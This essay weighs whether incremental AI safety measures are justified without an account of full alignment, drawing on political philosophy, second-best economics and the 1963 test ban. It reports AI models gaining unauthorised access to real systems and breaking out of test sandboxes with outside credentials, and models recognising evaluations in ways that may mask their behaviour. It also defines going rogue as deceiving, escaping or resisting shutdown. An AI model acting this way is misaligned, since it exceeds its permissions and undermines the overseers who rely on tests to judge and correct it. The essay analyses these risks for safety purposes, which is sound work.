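# Justifying partial reductions in AI risk without an account of full alignment

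## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue what the people who build and use it intend. This is difficult partly because developers train modern systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. They train a large network on human text, reward some of its outputs over others, and then have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to aim at. A gap between the intended aim and the learned one does little harm when a system only drafts letters, but it is more worrying in far more capable systems that act on their own. Power and resources help with almost any aim, so a system whose aim is slightly off could have reason to resist correction, hide what it is doing, or gather more power than anyone meant to give it.

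Nobody has a credible explanation of how to prevent this in systems much more capable than people. Meanwhile, companies and governments test models for dangerous abilities, restrict who may use them, and pass laws requiring developers to publish what they know about the risks. None of these steps ensures that an AI system has the right aims. Are they still worth taking, and how do they compare with plans that would end the danger?

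### Solving, handling, avoiding and failing

People mean different things by "solving alignment". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes these meanings in the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He starts from the outcome he wants to prevent, which he calls loss of control. He says an AI system "goes rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, such as misrepresenting its motives or abilities, interfering with its training, escaping the environment it runs in, or resisting shutdown. Humans lose control when AI systems go rogue on a scale that nobody can correct, and those systems end up as the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Many systems with different aims could bring this about piecemeal, even while competing with one another.

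A civilisation fails on the alignment problem if it loses control. Carlsmith describes three ways of not failing. A civilisation avoids the problem if it never builds superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own and far outperform human experts at nearly every cognitive task. It handles the problem if it builds them and stays safe, but can use them only for limited work, such as mathematical research, or under extreme confinement. It solves the problem if it builds them, stays safe, and can safely draw on their main beneficial abilities. Humanity is currently avoiding the problem, though Carlsmith adds that it may not do so for much longer.

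So solving the problem is only one way to avoid failure. A government that slows the building of superintelligent agents, or a company that learns to confine them, may contribute to a good outcome without knowing how to solve it.

Carlsmith's "solving" is also a modest standard, which one company could meet even if a careless competitor's AI had already gone rogue. He names several stricter standards and sets them aside. "Safety at all scales" would cover even the most powerful AI anyone could build. "Fully competitive safety" would require staying safe without falling behind even the most reckless developer. "Permanent safety" would rule out loss of control forever. "Complete alignment" would give AI systems exactly the values that humans would endorse after unlimited reflection. Carlsmith doubts that anyone needs this, because people can also limit a system's options, train it to respect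 rules such as not lying, and keep it open to correction.

Full alignment here means the condition in which AI systems of any capability reliably pursue what their makers intend. It is close to safety at all scales and does not require complete alignment. An account of full alignment is an explanation, good enough to act on, of how to reach that condition and how anyone would know it had been reached. It would have to settle what a system should aim at when its instructions conflict or don't cover the situation. It would also have to describe a training method that produces this aim rather than another that earns the same rewards, and give a reason to expect the aim to persist once the system is more capable than the people checking it. The hardest part may be devising a test that a system with a bad aim can't pass by behaving well while someone is watching. If the method costs much more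 than careless development, the account would also need to explain why competitors would use it anyway.

### Where things stood in December 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims much less than this. With each major release it publishes a system card, a long document of test results and risk judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". Three weeks earlier, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company had raised that rating from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment faults: motivated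 reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar intrusions by models from OpenAI, Meta and Google that came to light between July and September.

Anthropic can give a "low" rating without showing that a model is aligned, because the rating is an estimate of harm. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the argument in eight claims. Some are about the models' aims, such as the claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Others are about what would happen if the aims were bad: that models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. For the worst case, in which a model is pervasively misaligned and nobody knows, Anthropic claims only that mitigation of catastrophic harm is "somewhat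 likely". The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong: models might have stronger covert abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

That last possibility is a greater concern with the newest models. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, one underlying model with two levels of safeguards (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and again assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave the model more than 1,800 tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment). The model could complete most of them only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from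 outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Yet both new versions also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, which Anthropic concedes makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The drop from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or some of each, and the percentages alone don't show which. Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers, and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings.

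In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the system card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the "low" rating but objected to how Anthropic argued for it. Anthropic states its alignment case for each new model as a set of changes from the previous one. This time it conceded that the model had stronger covert abilities and that some supporting claims were weaker, but it kept its conclusion. Mowshowitz fears that a company can keep dismissing small changes this way until the original argument no longer holds.

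Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but that the right choices can make them very small and that building AI safely is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His claim is about what careful developers could achieve, not what they have achieved, and in the same essay he announces a delay in training the next model because the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts the hopeful part of this position without arguing for it.

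Optimists argue that training on vast amounts of human text seems to have given models a fair grasp of human values, which researchers in the 2010s did not know how to supply. They also argue that progress has come in small steps, so developers can make mistakes, survive them and correct them. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction if alignment research makes no further progress from 40–50% to 5–8%.

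Dalrymple's lower figure is still one chance in twenty, however, and the researchers whom Transformer interviewed repeatedly said that methods that work on today's models have not been tested on systems smarter than humans. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, described the field as working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger called overseeing smarter-than-human systems the crucial untested problem, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, expects many methods to break down there. By November Amodei was writing that AI was passing human abilities in one domain after another. If he is right, the conditions that made the work easy are going away.

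### Incremental measures and ambitious strategies

An incremental measure is a step that lowers AI risk somewhat, with no claim that the remaining risk is low. Anthropic's delay in training its next model is an example. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the start of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

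An ambitious strategy is a plan that would make AI risk low if it succeeded, whether by solving alignment or by halting development. Carlsmith describes one in the third essay of his series, based on his understanding of the thinking of the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing alignment organisation. Frontier AI development would first pause worldwide, and then people with enhanced minds, or faithful computer emulations of human brains, would work on alignment. This plan and Anthropic's both involve delay, but they differ in how much safer the world would be if they worked.

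Lasting safety is a state in which the risk of AI catastrophe stays negligible for a long time. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay proposed nearly the same idea, called "endgame", and defined "long" as long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully. A worldwide halt that governments could verify would qualify if it held for generations, but not if it collapsed after two years, even if the risk was very low during those two years.

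### The simple argument

The case for incremental measures fits in one line. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without a measure and *q* the probability with it. The difference, *p* − *q*, is the measure's marginal reduction. If *L* is the loss in a catastrophe and *c* the cost of the measure, in the same units, the measure is worth taking when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a safeguard lowers the probability of human extinction from 6% to 5.9%. With about eight billion people alive, that reduction saves eight million lives in expectation, and most safeguards cost very little by comparison. We can make this comparison without knowing how alignment works, just as someone can know that a seat belt is worth wearing without knowing how to prevent all car crashes.

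Carlsmith gives the argument more structure. How hard alignment is depends on technical facts that nobody controls and nobody yet knows, which he calls the problem profile. The overall probability of failure is the probability of each profile multiplied by the probability of failing if that profile is the true one, summed over all of them:

P(failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(failure | profile).

In an example with invented numbers, there is a 70% chance that alignment is moderately difficult, in which case humanity has a 10% chance of failing, and a 30% chance that it is very difficult, in which case humanity has an 80% chance of failing. The total chance of failure is 7% + 24% = 31%. A measure that halves the chance of failure only in the moderate case lowers the total to 27.5%. This is why Carlsmith sets the goal of raising civilisation's competence at the margin, and warns that people who insist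 on provably safe systems may neglect duller methods that would help.

The same calculation also gives advocates of ambitious strategies an argument. Of the 27.5 points of risk that remain, 24 come from the world where alignment is very difficult, and the measure has not reduced them. Carlsmith himself finds it disturbing how many approaches seem to amount to accepting death if the problem turns out to be hard.

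### Five questions

The inequality is sound, but it takes *p* − *q* as given, and nobody can look that value up. How strongly the argument applies in a particular case depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the measure lower risk once its interactions count too? A careful company that delays training may make its own models safer and lose ground to a less careful rival. The effect on total risk could then have the opposite sign from the effect on the company's own.

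2. Is the reduction large enough to matter? Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, has said that companies would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors, as Transformer reports. Set against that distance, doubling a system's safety is almost nothing. Set against eight billion lives, it may be a great deal.

3. What does the measure do to risk later? A catastrophe that does not happen this year can happen next year. The probabilities *p* and *q* have to cover the whole period in which it could occur, including any later period in which people use the safety they have gained to build something more dangerous.

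4. Does it help or hinder larger measures? Amodei argues that good practice at one company draws others upward, partly because recruits ask for it. Mowshowitz answers that a safety-minded company at the front of the field also draws others into the race towards superintelligence. A small reform might likewise prepare the public for a large one, or persuade it that the matter is in hand.

5. Can we learn from its failures? Garriga-Alonso's confidence rests on the chance to fail many times and improve. For that, a failure has to be both survivable and visible, and a safety test that a model has learned to recognise can fail without anyone noticing.

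## Reform without an ideal: the dispute between Sen, Simmons and Gaus

Political philosophers have no agreed account of a perfectly just society, yet governments still have to decide whether to raise the minimum wage or open a border. For decades, philosophers have disputed whether reformers need to know what perfect justice would be before they can tell which reforms to make. This dispute is the closest parallel in philosophy to the question of whether partial AI safety measures make sense without an account of full alignment.

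John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms of the debate, thought that reformers need an ideal of justice. His ideal theory describes the principles of a perfectly just society, whose members accept those principles and live by them in reasonably favourable conditions. Non-ideal theory deals with the injustices people actually face. Rawls held that ideal theory comes first because it alone gives a systematic grasp of these more pressing problems, and it supplies a long-term goal for reform.

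Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, rejected this order in a 2006 article and then in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He argued that we can tell that abolishing slavery makes a society more just without knowing what a perfect society would be like, just as we can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing the height of Everest. In *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, Valentini separates two claims in Sen's case. The first is that an account of perfect justice is unnecessary for comparing societies, since nobody needs one to recognise that arbitrary imprisonment, or famine in a rich world, is unjust. The second is that such an account is insufficient, since describing the ideal doesn't tell us how to measure how far two imperfect societies are from it.

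The philosopher A. John Simmons saw a danger in choosing reforms only by comparing the available options. A reform can remove one injustice and still "permanently block" movement towards a just society overall (quoted in Barrett 2020, *Social Reform in a Complex World*). Similarly, a climber who always goes uphill will reach the nearest summit, but a deep valley may separate it from Everest. Simmons accepted, however, that some present injustices are too serious to leave in place for the sake of a distant goal.

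### Benchmark, target and gauge

Sen and Simmons disagree less than they seem to, because an ideal of justice could serve three different purposes. It could be a benchmark for ranking societies by how close they come to it, a target that reformers try to reach, or a standard for what reformers may do along the way.

Sen's argument defeats the claim that we need perfection as a benchmark for comparison. Some defenders of Rawls retreat to a subtler claim: we may see that one society is more just than another without any ideal in mind, but what makes it more just is that it lies closer to the ideal. Closer in what respect, though? If it contains less oppression, then the smaller amount of oppression already explains why it is better, and the oppression-free society adds nothing to the explanation. If its institutions merely look more like ideal ones, the ranking can come out wrong. Valentini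 mentions affirmative action, which a society full of racial prejudice may need in order to give people equal opportunities, but which would be unfair in a society free of prejudice. Abolishing the policy would make the prejudiced society look more like the ideal one and leave it less just. (Valentini uses the case in Rawls's defence, since his ideal consists of principles rather than particular institutions.)

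Valentini's main objection is that Sen's argument counts against comparative theory as much as ideal theory, because we need neither to know that slavery and torture are unjust. We need theory when our intuitions don't settle a question, such as whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some of its citizens is more unjust than one that leaves some of them destitute, or whether it is worse to keep the death penalty or to abolish it and suffer many more serious crimes. Rawls's principles settle some questions of this kind, because they rank violations of basic liberties as more serious than unequal opportunities, and unequal opportunities as more serious than a failure to benefit the worst off. They don't settle how to weigh one basic liberty against another, which Valentini regards as unfinished work rather than a defect. She is right that hard cases need principles, but principles that rank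 imperfect societies are already the kind of comparative standard Sen wanted, and reformers can apply them without first describing a society that satisfies them completely.

An ideal is harder to do without when the question is whether reform is complete. Robeyns (2010), in *Are transcendental theories of justice redundant?*, considers liberal societies where many citizens believe that men and women are already treated justly. To assess that belief, someone has to specify what full gender justice would require and check whether the society meets those conditions. Valentini adds that if justice has a point beyond which no improvement is possible, we have a practical interest in knowing where that point is. The same need arises in AI safety, where some researchers already think that current methods will be enough. Improving test results can't establish this unless we also know what "enough"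 would require.

Pablo Gilabert defends a more modest role for ideals. Imagining a very different society can suggest reforms that nobody would have found by tinkering, and it can stop people from accepting an arrangement merely because it is familiar. Barrett objects only to using the ideal as a target, which is compatible with Gilabert's suggestion that the ideal helps people see where existing arrangements fall short. Studying history or imagining a dystopia could also help with this, so ideal theory can be useful without having to come first.

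Simmons argues that reform needs a target, and Robeyns illustrates the argument with numbers. A society scores 50 on a scale where 100 is perfect justice. One reform would raise it to 70, but from there it could reach 80 at best. Another would raise it only to 55 but open a way to 95. Reformers who look one step ahead choose the first and give up 15 points in the long run. Robeyns concludes that they need a map of the whole route, including the ultimate goal. She is right that they need a map, but her example doesn't show that it must include the goal. Reformers can choose the second reform by comparing where the two paths lead, 95 against 80, and neither path reaches 100.

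Sen's argument doesn't address the third job, because he asks which society is better, not what people may do to bring it about. Rawls thought that the permissible forms of protest depend partly on how unjust a society is. But an ideal is an awkward guide to what is permissible, since a perfectly just society would be peaceful, yet force against a despot may be justified. Defenders answer that reformers should honour the values behind the ideal instead of copying its features, but then those values set the limits on protest and the ideal again adds little. Comparison leaves a similar question open for AI. A safeguard that lowers the chance of human extinction from 6% to 5.9% is worth adopting, but that does not show that a company may impose the remaining 5.9% risk on everyone else.

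### Gaus's rugged landscape

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus used models from evolutionary biology and the study of complex systems to examine how often a society would face the problem Simmons describes, and whether it could know enough to solve it. The *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018), with essays by Scott Page, David Wiens and others and a reply by Gaus, contains small worked versions of his model.

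Page imagines a society that can organise each of ten areas of life through a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible arrangements. These can be placed on a map, with similar arrangements close together and height representing justice. If each area contributed to justice separately, the map would show a single smooth mountain, and every change towards the ideal would increase justice. When areas affect one another, the landscape becomes rugged, with many peaks of different heights. In Page's illustration, the ideal scores 100, an arrangement that differs from it in two areas scores 80, and one that differs in eight areas scores 90, so the arrangement less similar to the ideal is more just.

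The underlying mathematics comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who modelled organisms with N genes, each linked to K others. When K is 0, each gene contributes to fitness independently, and organisms that differ by one gene have similar fitness. When K is N − 1, every gene depends on every other, and changing one gene can make fitness much higher or lower. In all but the smoothest cases there are local peaks, where changing any single gene lowers fitness even though a higher peak exists elsewhere.

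In his reply, Gaus gives the example of a society with four areas, whose ideal is a form of market socialism. At present a bureaucracy supplies public goods and markets handle everything else, which gives the society a justice score of 50. Putting public goods to a vote would bring the society closer to the ideal, but with incomes still unequal the rich might capture the votes, and the score would fall to 40. Letting a bureaucracy set the distribution of incomes might raise the score to 60 but would move the society away from the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma The Choice, in which a society must decide between a fairly certain local gain and the pursuit of a much less certain ideal.

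Either option can be better, depending on how likely the step down is to lead to the ideal. Suppose the step down to 40 eventually leads to the ideal, worth 100, with probability *π*, and otherwise leaves the society at 40. Its expected score is 40 + 60*π*, which beats a secure 60 only if *π* is more than one third. An ambitious strategy for AI can pass or fail the same kind of test. The one-third threshold applies only if the local gain lasts, and a reduction in AI risk may not.

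*π* is hard to estimate. Page observes that a society that knew where the ideal was and how high it stood would suffer only a temporary loss on the way there. Gaus doubts that we could know this, because social science has studied arrangements fairly close to our own. Barrett explains the resulting problem, which Gaus calls error inflation. We can check a prediction about a higher minimum wage against what happens and correct the model, but we can't do this for a society that has never existed. An error about one institution therefore spreads to predictions about all the institutions connected to it. Gaus claims that The Choice is nearly inevitable given his assumptions, but accepts that critics may dispute whether the model applies.

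### The second best in numbers

Economists met the same problem earlier. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved what they called the general theory of second best. If a market must meet several conditions to reach its optimum and can't meet one of them, meeting more of the others doesn't necessarily improve it. A market that fails two conditions can even leave some people better off, and no one worse off, than a market that fails only one.

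An example with invented figures shows how this could happen with AI. In one reform, a careful company delays its most powerful model to do more safety work. In the other, a law requires all developers to pass outside tests before they release a model. The probability of catastrophe in each case is:

| | No law | Law |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10% | 9% |
| Delay | 12% | 2% |

Without the law, the delay lets less careful rivals take the lead, and risk rises from 10% to 12%. With the law, rivals can't get ahead by skipping tests, so the extra safety work is effective and the same delay lowers risk from 9% to 2%. The delay therefore has no single marginal effect on risk, since it adds 2 percentage points without the law and removes 7 with it.

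Adding up the separate effects also gives the wrong answer for the two reforms together. The delay adds 2 points and the law removes 1, so simple addition predicts a risk of 11%. The interaction accounts for the other 9 points:

2 − 12 − 9 + 10 = −9.

Now suppose the law is politically impossible. The best combination includes both reforms, so a company trying to get as close to it as possible would still delay, which would make the world more dangerous. But the theorem doesn't imply that partial measures usually backfire. The law lowers risk on its own, and a government could adopt it without waiting for the company.

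Barrett calls this kind of interaction combinatorial complexity, in which features of a society together produce outcomes that differ from the sum of their separate effects. He also describes transitional complexity, in which one change makes another easier or harder to bring about later. A reform may cause lock-in by creating groups with an interest in keeping things as they are, or backlash by provoking a campaign to reverse it. In Barrett's example, even if generous welfare programmes and open borders would be good both separately and together, opening the borders first might weaken public support for welfare and make it impossible to have both.

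Transitional complexity makes the order of the two AI reforms important. Leave aside the risk that people run in between, and let *s* be the probability that the law follows if the company delays first. The eventual risk is then

2*s* + 12(1 − *s*) = 12 − 10*s*,

expressed in percentage points. The delay does better than the original 10% only if the law is more than 20% likely to follow. If the law comes first and the delay follows with probability *t*, the eventual risk is 9 − 7*t*, which is below 10% for any value of *t*. With *t* at one half it is 5.5%, and delaying first could beat that only if *s* were above 65%.

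Choosing between these options requires the four risks in the table and an estimate of how each reform affects the chance of the other. A description of a world with no AI risk supplies none of these figures. The combination with a 2% chance of catastrophe is the best of the four options, but it isn't an ideal, and we didn't need to identify it before comparing them. This is the strongest part of Sen's case, although the effect of one reform on another makes these comparisons much harder than comparing the heights of mountains, which are independent of each other.

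### Institutions that get better at improving

Barrett accepts Simmons's warning that solving problems one at a time can do harm in the long run, but he thinks nobody can predict the future well enough to use an ideal as a guide instead. Reformers would have to know which arrangements are achievable, which of those is most just, and which changes today would lead to it. Their predictions become less reliable as they consider larger changes and look further ahead, and reaching an ideal usually requires large changes over a long time.

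People are better at judging a reform after trying it than at predicting what it will do. Barrett therefore proposes that reformers make institutions more "progressive", by which he means better at improving, whatever the final destination. Such institutions can try many solutions, learn from the results, keep what works and drop what doesn't. A reform with a smaller immediate benefit may be the better choice if people learn more from it or it leaves more options open. Lock-in isn't always bad on this view, since a society needs to make its successes last while keeping its failures easy to undo.

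This could happen centrally, with voters authorising reforms as experiments, watching the results and voting again, or through many jurisdictions that try different rules at once and copy what works. Barrett sees little conflict between the two approaches, since a democracy can leave room for local experiments, and local experiments need some common government to share information and limit the harm they do to outsiders.

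One objection is that the perfectly progressive society would be as hard to identify as the perfectly just one. Barrett replies that reformers don't have to identify it. They can look for particular obstacles to learning, such as a tendency for rules to change in favour of the rich and powerful, and remove them one by one. This reply is consistent with the rest of his view, but it relies on short-term judgements about which changes will help people learn, and those judgements can be wrong too.

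A published reply to Barrett argues that ideal theory still has a place in a complex world. Its defenders have several ways to cope with complexity, which are persuasive together although none wholly succeeds alone. A fixed ideal would fail because circumstances, and with them the best social arrangements, change while a society is reforming. A dynamic ideal, which reformers revise as circumstances change, could still guide them. This is a fair answer to the objection that ideal theorists draw up a blueprint and refuse to amend it. It is less effective against Gaus, since reformers who expect to revise their ideal have little reason to give up a fairly certain gain for it today. As Karl Popper warned, the steps they have already taken may lead away from the revised goal. A dynamic ideal seems most useful for choosing between reforms of roughly equal near-term value and for suggesting reforms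 to try.

### How far the argument carries to AI

Barrett divides the evaluation of any reform into two steps. To assess a minimum wage, for example, we first predict its effects on jobs, prices and incomes, and then judge whether those effects make society more just. An ideal of justice helps only with the second step, if it helps at all. For catastrophic AI risk, that step is comparatively easy because almost everyone prefers a lower chance of catastrophe. Predicting a reform's effects is hard, and an account of full alignment would help with this because much of it would be a technical explanation rather than a standard of value.

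Sen's argument therefore only partly applies here. Knowing the height of Everest doesn't help us compare two smaller mountains, but having a way to measure height does, and an account of full alignment would partly be a way to measure alignment. Researchers could use it, for instance, to tell whether Mythos 5.2 broke out of its sandbox less often than Mythos 5.1 because it behaves better or because it recognises tests more often. But they don't need the whole account to make progress on this question. A reliable way to tell when a model has recognised a test would improve the comparison, even if nobody yet knew how to align a system more capable than its overseers.

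Some measures are easier to justify than others without an account of full alignment. Restricting who may use a model that can help design weapons keeps it from some dangerous people, whatever the model's own aims, though this assumes that the model can't get around the restriction. A test of whether a model would deceive its developers is harder to justify without such an account, because the test is useful only if the model behaves in much the same way when nobody is testing it.

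Barrett's proposal applies to AI where failures are visible and small enough to survive. Developers can release a model to a few users, watch what goes wrong and withdraw it. But Barrett rules out experiments that impose severe risks on people who have not accepted them, and he is wary of policies that are hard to reverse. This gives both a moral and a prudential reason not to build a system that nobody could shut down. His method relies on people being able to judge a change after it has happened, so it offers little protection against a failure that stays hidden until it is too late to correct.

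AI researchers also disagree about what alignment is. In the machine-learning conference paper *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ideals that go by the name. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what people want. "Social judiciousness" requires that a system not create or worsen harmful social trends in the setting where people use it. "Takeover avoidance" requires that very capable future systems not pursue undesirable effects in the real world. Full alignment combines reliability with most of takeover avoidance. It leaves out much of social judiciousness, because a recommendation system can maximise clicks as its designers intended and still encourage addiction or polarisation.

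These ideals can conflict. Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Reducing hallucination makes a model more reliable and limits the spread of misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which a researcher worried about takeover may not welcome without specific countermeasures. Similarly, developers can train a model to keep objectionable thoughts out of its written reasoning, which pleases users but may teach the model to hide its intentions. Jha and colleagues offer these as conceptual examples and leave it to future research to measure how often reducing hallucination increases a model's capacity for deception.

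The conflict is less of a problem for someone choosing between safety measures than for someone trying to describe perfect alignment. We can rank measures by their effect on the chance of catastrophe without deciding what the ideal system would be like. But this ranking ignores other harms, so a measure that ranks high may still be a bad idea overall.

Some measures serve several ideals at once. Jha and colleagues mention evaluations by outside parties and filtering harmful material out of training data. People still have to say which danger they mean. The European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and to evaluating models with suitable technical tools, but does not distinguish between the ideals when it discusses audits. An auditor could conduct a sound audit of a model for demographic bias when the regulator was worried about its ability to copy itself to other computers.

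## Partial gains and larger aims: the 1963 test ban and the Montreal Protocol

In the earlier example, the company's delay was worth making only if the testing law was likely enough to follow. Reformers usually have to guess how likely the next step is. Socialists argued for most of a century about whether shorter working hours and factory laws brought the end of capitalism closer or postponed it. Much of what they said applies to any partial measure, including the 1963 test ban and the Montreal Protocol. Both treaties began with partial limits. Progress on nuclear testing then stalled for decades, while the limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer grew into a near-total ban.

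### Bernstein, Luxemburg and Gorz

Many German Social Democrats of the 1890s expected capitalism to collapse and wanted their party to prepare for the crash. Eduard Bernstein's *Evolutionary Socialism* (1899) denied that a crash was coming. Bernstein argued that more people owned property than before, the middle classes were surviving, and large farms were not displacing small ones. Factory laws, elected local governments and legal trade unions were already restraining employers. He concluded that steady advance was more likely to bring lasting success than a crash.

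Bernstein became notorious for writing that the movement meant everything to him and the "final aim of socialism" nothing. He explained that he cared about socialist principles but not about the exact form of the final arrangement. In a later preface, he added that he could not believe in final aims at all, which puts him close to Sen.

Rosa Luxemburg replied in *Reform or Revolution* that people who choose reform in place of taking power have chosen "a different goal", a milder capitalism, rather than a slower route to the same one. She called the daily struggle for reforms the party's means and revolution its aim, and she objected only when reform replaced revolution as the aim.

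Luxemburg's best argument is that reforms could dismantle feudalism but cannot dismantle capitalism. Feudal lords held their power through legal privileges, such as labour dues and inheritance taxes, which a government could repeal one at a time. No law forces workers to take factory jobs. They take them because they own nothing to live on, so there is no privilege to repeal. Luxemburg compares Bernstein to a policeman in a Russian story who seizes a rascal by the collar and discovers that he has no collar. If she is right, a series of reforms can end a system only when the system is made of parts that reforms can remove. Readers can accept that point even if they reject her economics.

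Luxemburg also answered Bernstein's fear that workers might take power too early. She thought they would probably win and lose power more than once, and that the lost attempts would give them the political maturity to keep it. This argument supports ambitious strategies that are likely to fail at first, but it assumes that the people who fail can try again. Luxemburg herself could not, because soldiers killed her in January 1919 after a failed rising in Berlin.

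The Austrian-French writer André Gorz tried to get past this choice in *Strategy for Labor* (1964). *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (Engler and Engler, 2021) recounts his view that communists had waited thirty years for a collapse while capitalism became able to contain its crises. Some refused improvements for fear of making the system more bearable. Gorz answered that workers didn't yet have the power to abolish capitalism but might gain it through the right partial victories, which he called "non-reformist reforms".

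Gorz never gave precise criteria for a non-reformist reform, but Engler and Engler find three themes in his work. The reform is a step towards a stated larger aim. People win it through their own effort and become better organised in the process, as they would by winning a raise through a hard strike but not by being granted the same raise by their employer. It also moves power from those who defend the present order to those who want to change it. Whether a demand qualifies can depend on its terms. In Gorz's example, a programme to build 500,000 homes could qualify if it expropriated landowners and created a public building service, but not if it only subsidised private developers.

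The third theme is the best reply to critics who say that only the struggle matters and that no reform is transformative in itself. A change in who holds power outlasts the campaign that produced it. Still, Gorz expected opponents to gradually weaken any gain that its supporters did not follow up. Ronzoni (2018), in *On Being Radical for Non-Ideal Reasons*, raises a further possibility, though she does not recommend it. If a moderate settlement is unstable, and market forces will eventually escape its constraints, reformers may have reason to aim for something more radical than they would want in a better world.

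### Turning the distinction into a test

Gorz's themes can be put as three questions about any partial measure. Does it come with a stated larger aim? Does the campaign for it leave supporters of that aim better organised? Once the measure is in force, are those supporters stronger relative to opponents of the next step than they would have been without it?

The third question matters most because it bears directly on the chance of getting the larger reform. Suppose the full reform is worth 1 and the partial measure achieves a share *f* of that. Let *r*₀ be the chance of winning the full reform if campaigners reject the partial measure and hold out, and *r*₁ the chance of winning it later if they accept. Accepting is better when

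*f* + (1 − *f*) × *r*₁ > *r*₀.

If the partial measure achieves a fifth of the benefit and holding out has a 50% chance of success, accepting the measure is worthwhile only if *r*₁ is above 37.5%. So it can be worth accepting even if it cuts the larger reform's chances from 50% to 38%. If holding out has only a 10% chance, campaigners should accept the fifth even if doing so eliminates any chance of the larger reform. The formula leaves out timing, which usually favours the partial measure because its benefits come sooner. It also leaves out the possibility that holding out wins a better compromise.

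The fear that a small measure will crowd out a large one is therefore a good reason to reject the small one only when the large one has a fair chance and the small one achieves little.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain spent five years trying to ban all nuclear tests. They stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated, but the moratorium broke down in September 1961. In 1962, countries set off 178 nuclear explosions, more than in any other year.

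The negotiators could not agree on inspection. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the air, but an underground test was hard to tell from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would discover how far it had exaggerated its stock of deliverable weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency records that Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year in December 1962, and that talks deadlocked over this within weeks. In May 1963, 34 American senators proposed settling for a partial ban. On 5 August, the three governments signed one that forbade tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

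The before-and-after totals below are sums of the yearly figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The figures include the two bombs dropped on Japan and count the few underwater tests as atmospheric.

| | 1945–1963 | 1964–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| US, Soviet Union/Russia and UK, atmospheric | 457 | 0 |
| US, Soviet Union/Russia and UK, underground | 136 | 1,199 |
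| Other countries, atmospheric | 4 | 69 |
| Other countries, underground | 5 | 183 |
| Total | 602 | 1,451 |

The three original parties kept their promise and moved their testing underground. France and China refused to sign and carried out the 69 later atmospheric tests, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

Fallout still fell quickly, because the heaviest testers had stopped adding to it. Japan's Ministry of the Environment reports that the average yearly dose from tritium, a radioactive product of the tests, peaked at 7.2 microsieverts in 1962 and fell to 0.01 by 1999. The dose from all global fallout was about 130 microsieverts a year in 1963 and is now about 10. These doses were small for most people, who receive around 2,400 microsieverts a year from natural sources, but people living near the test sites received much higher doses. Some of the decline would have followed any pause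 in testing, but the treaty made the pause last, which the moratorium had failed to do.

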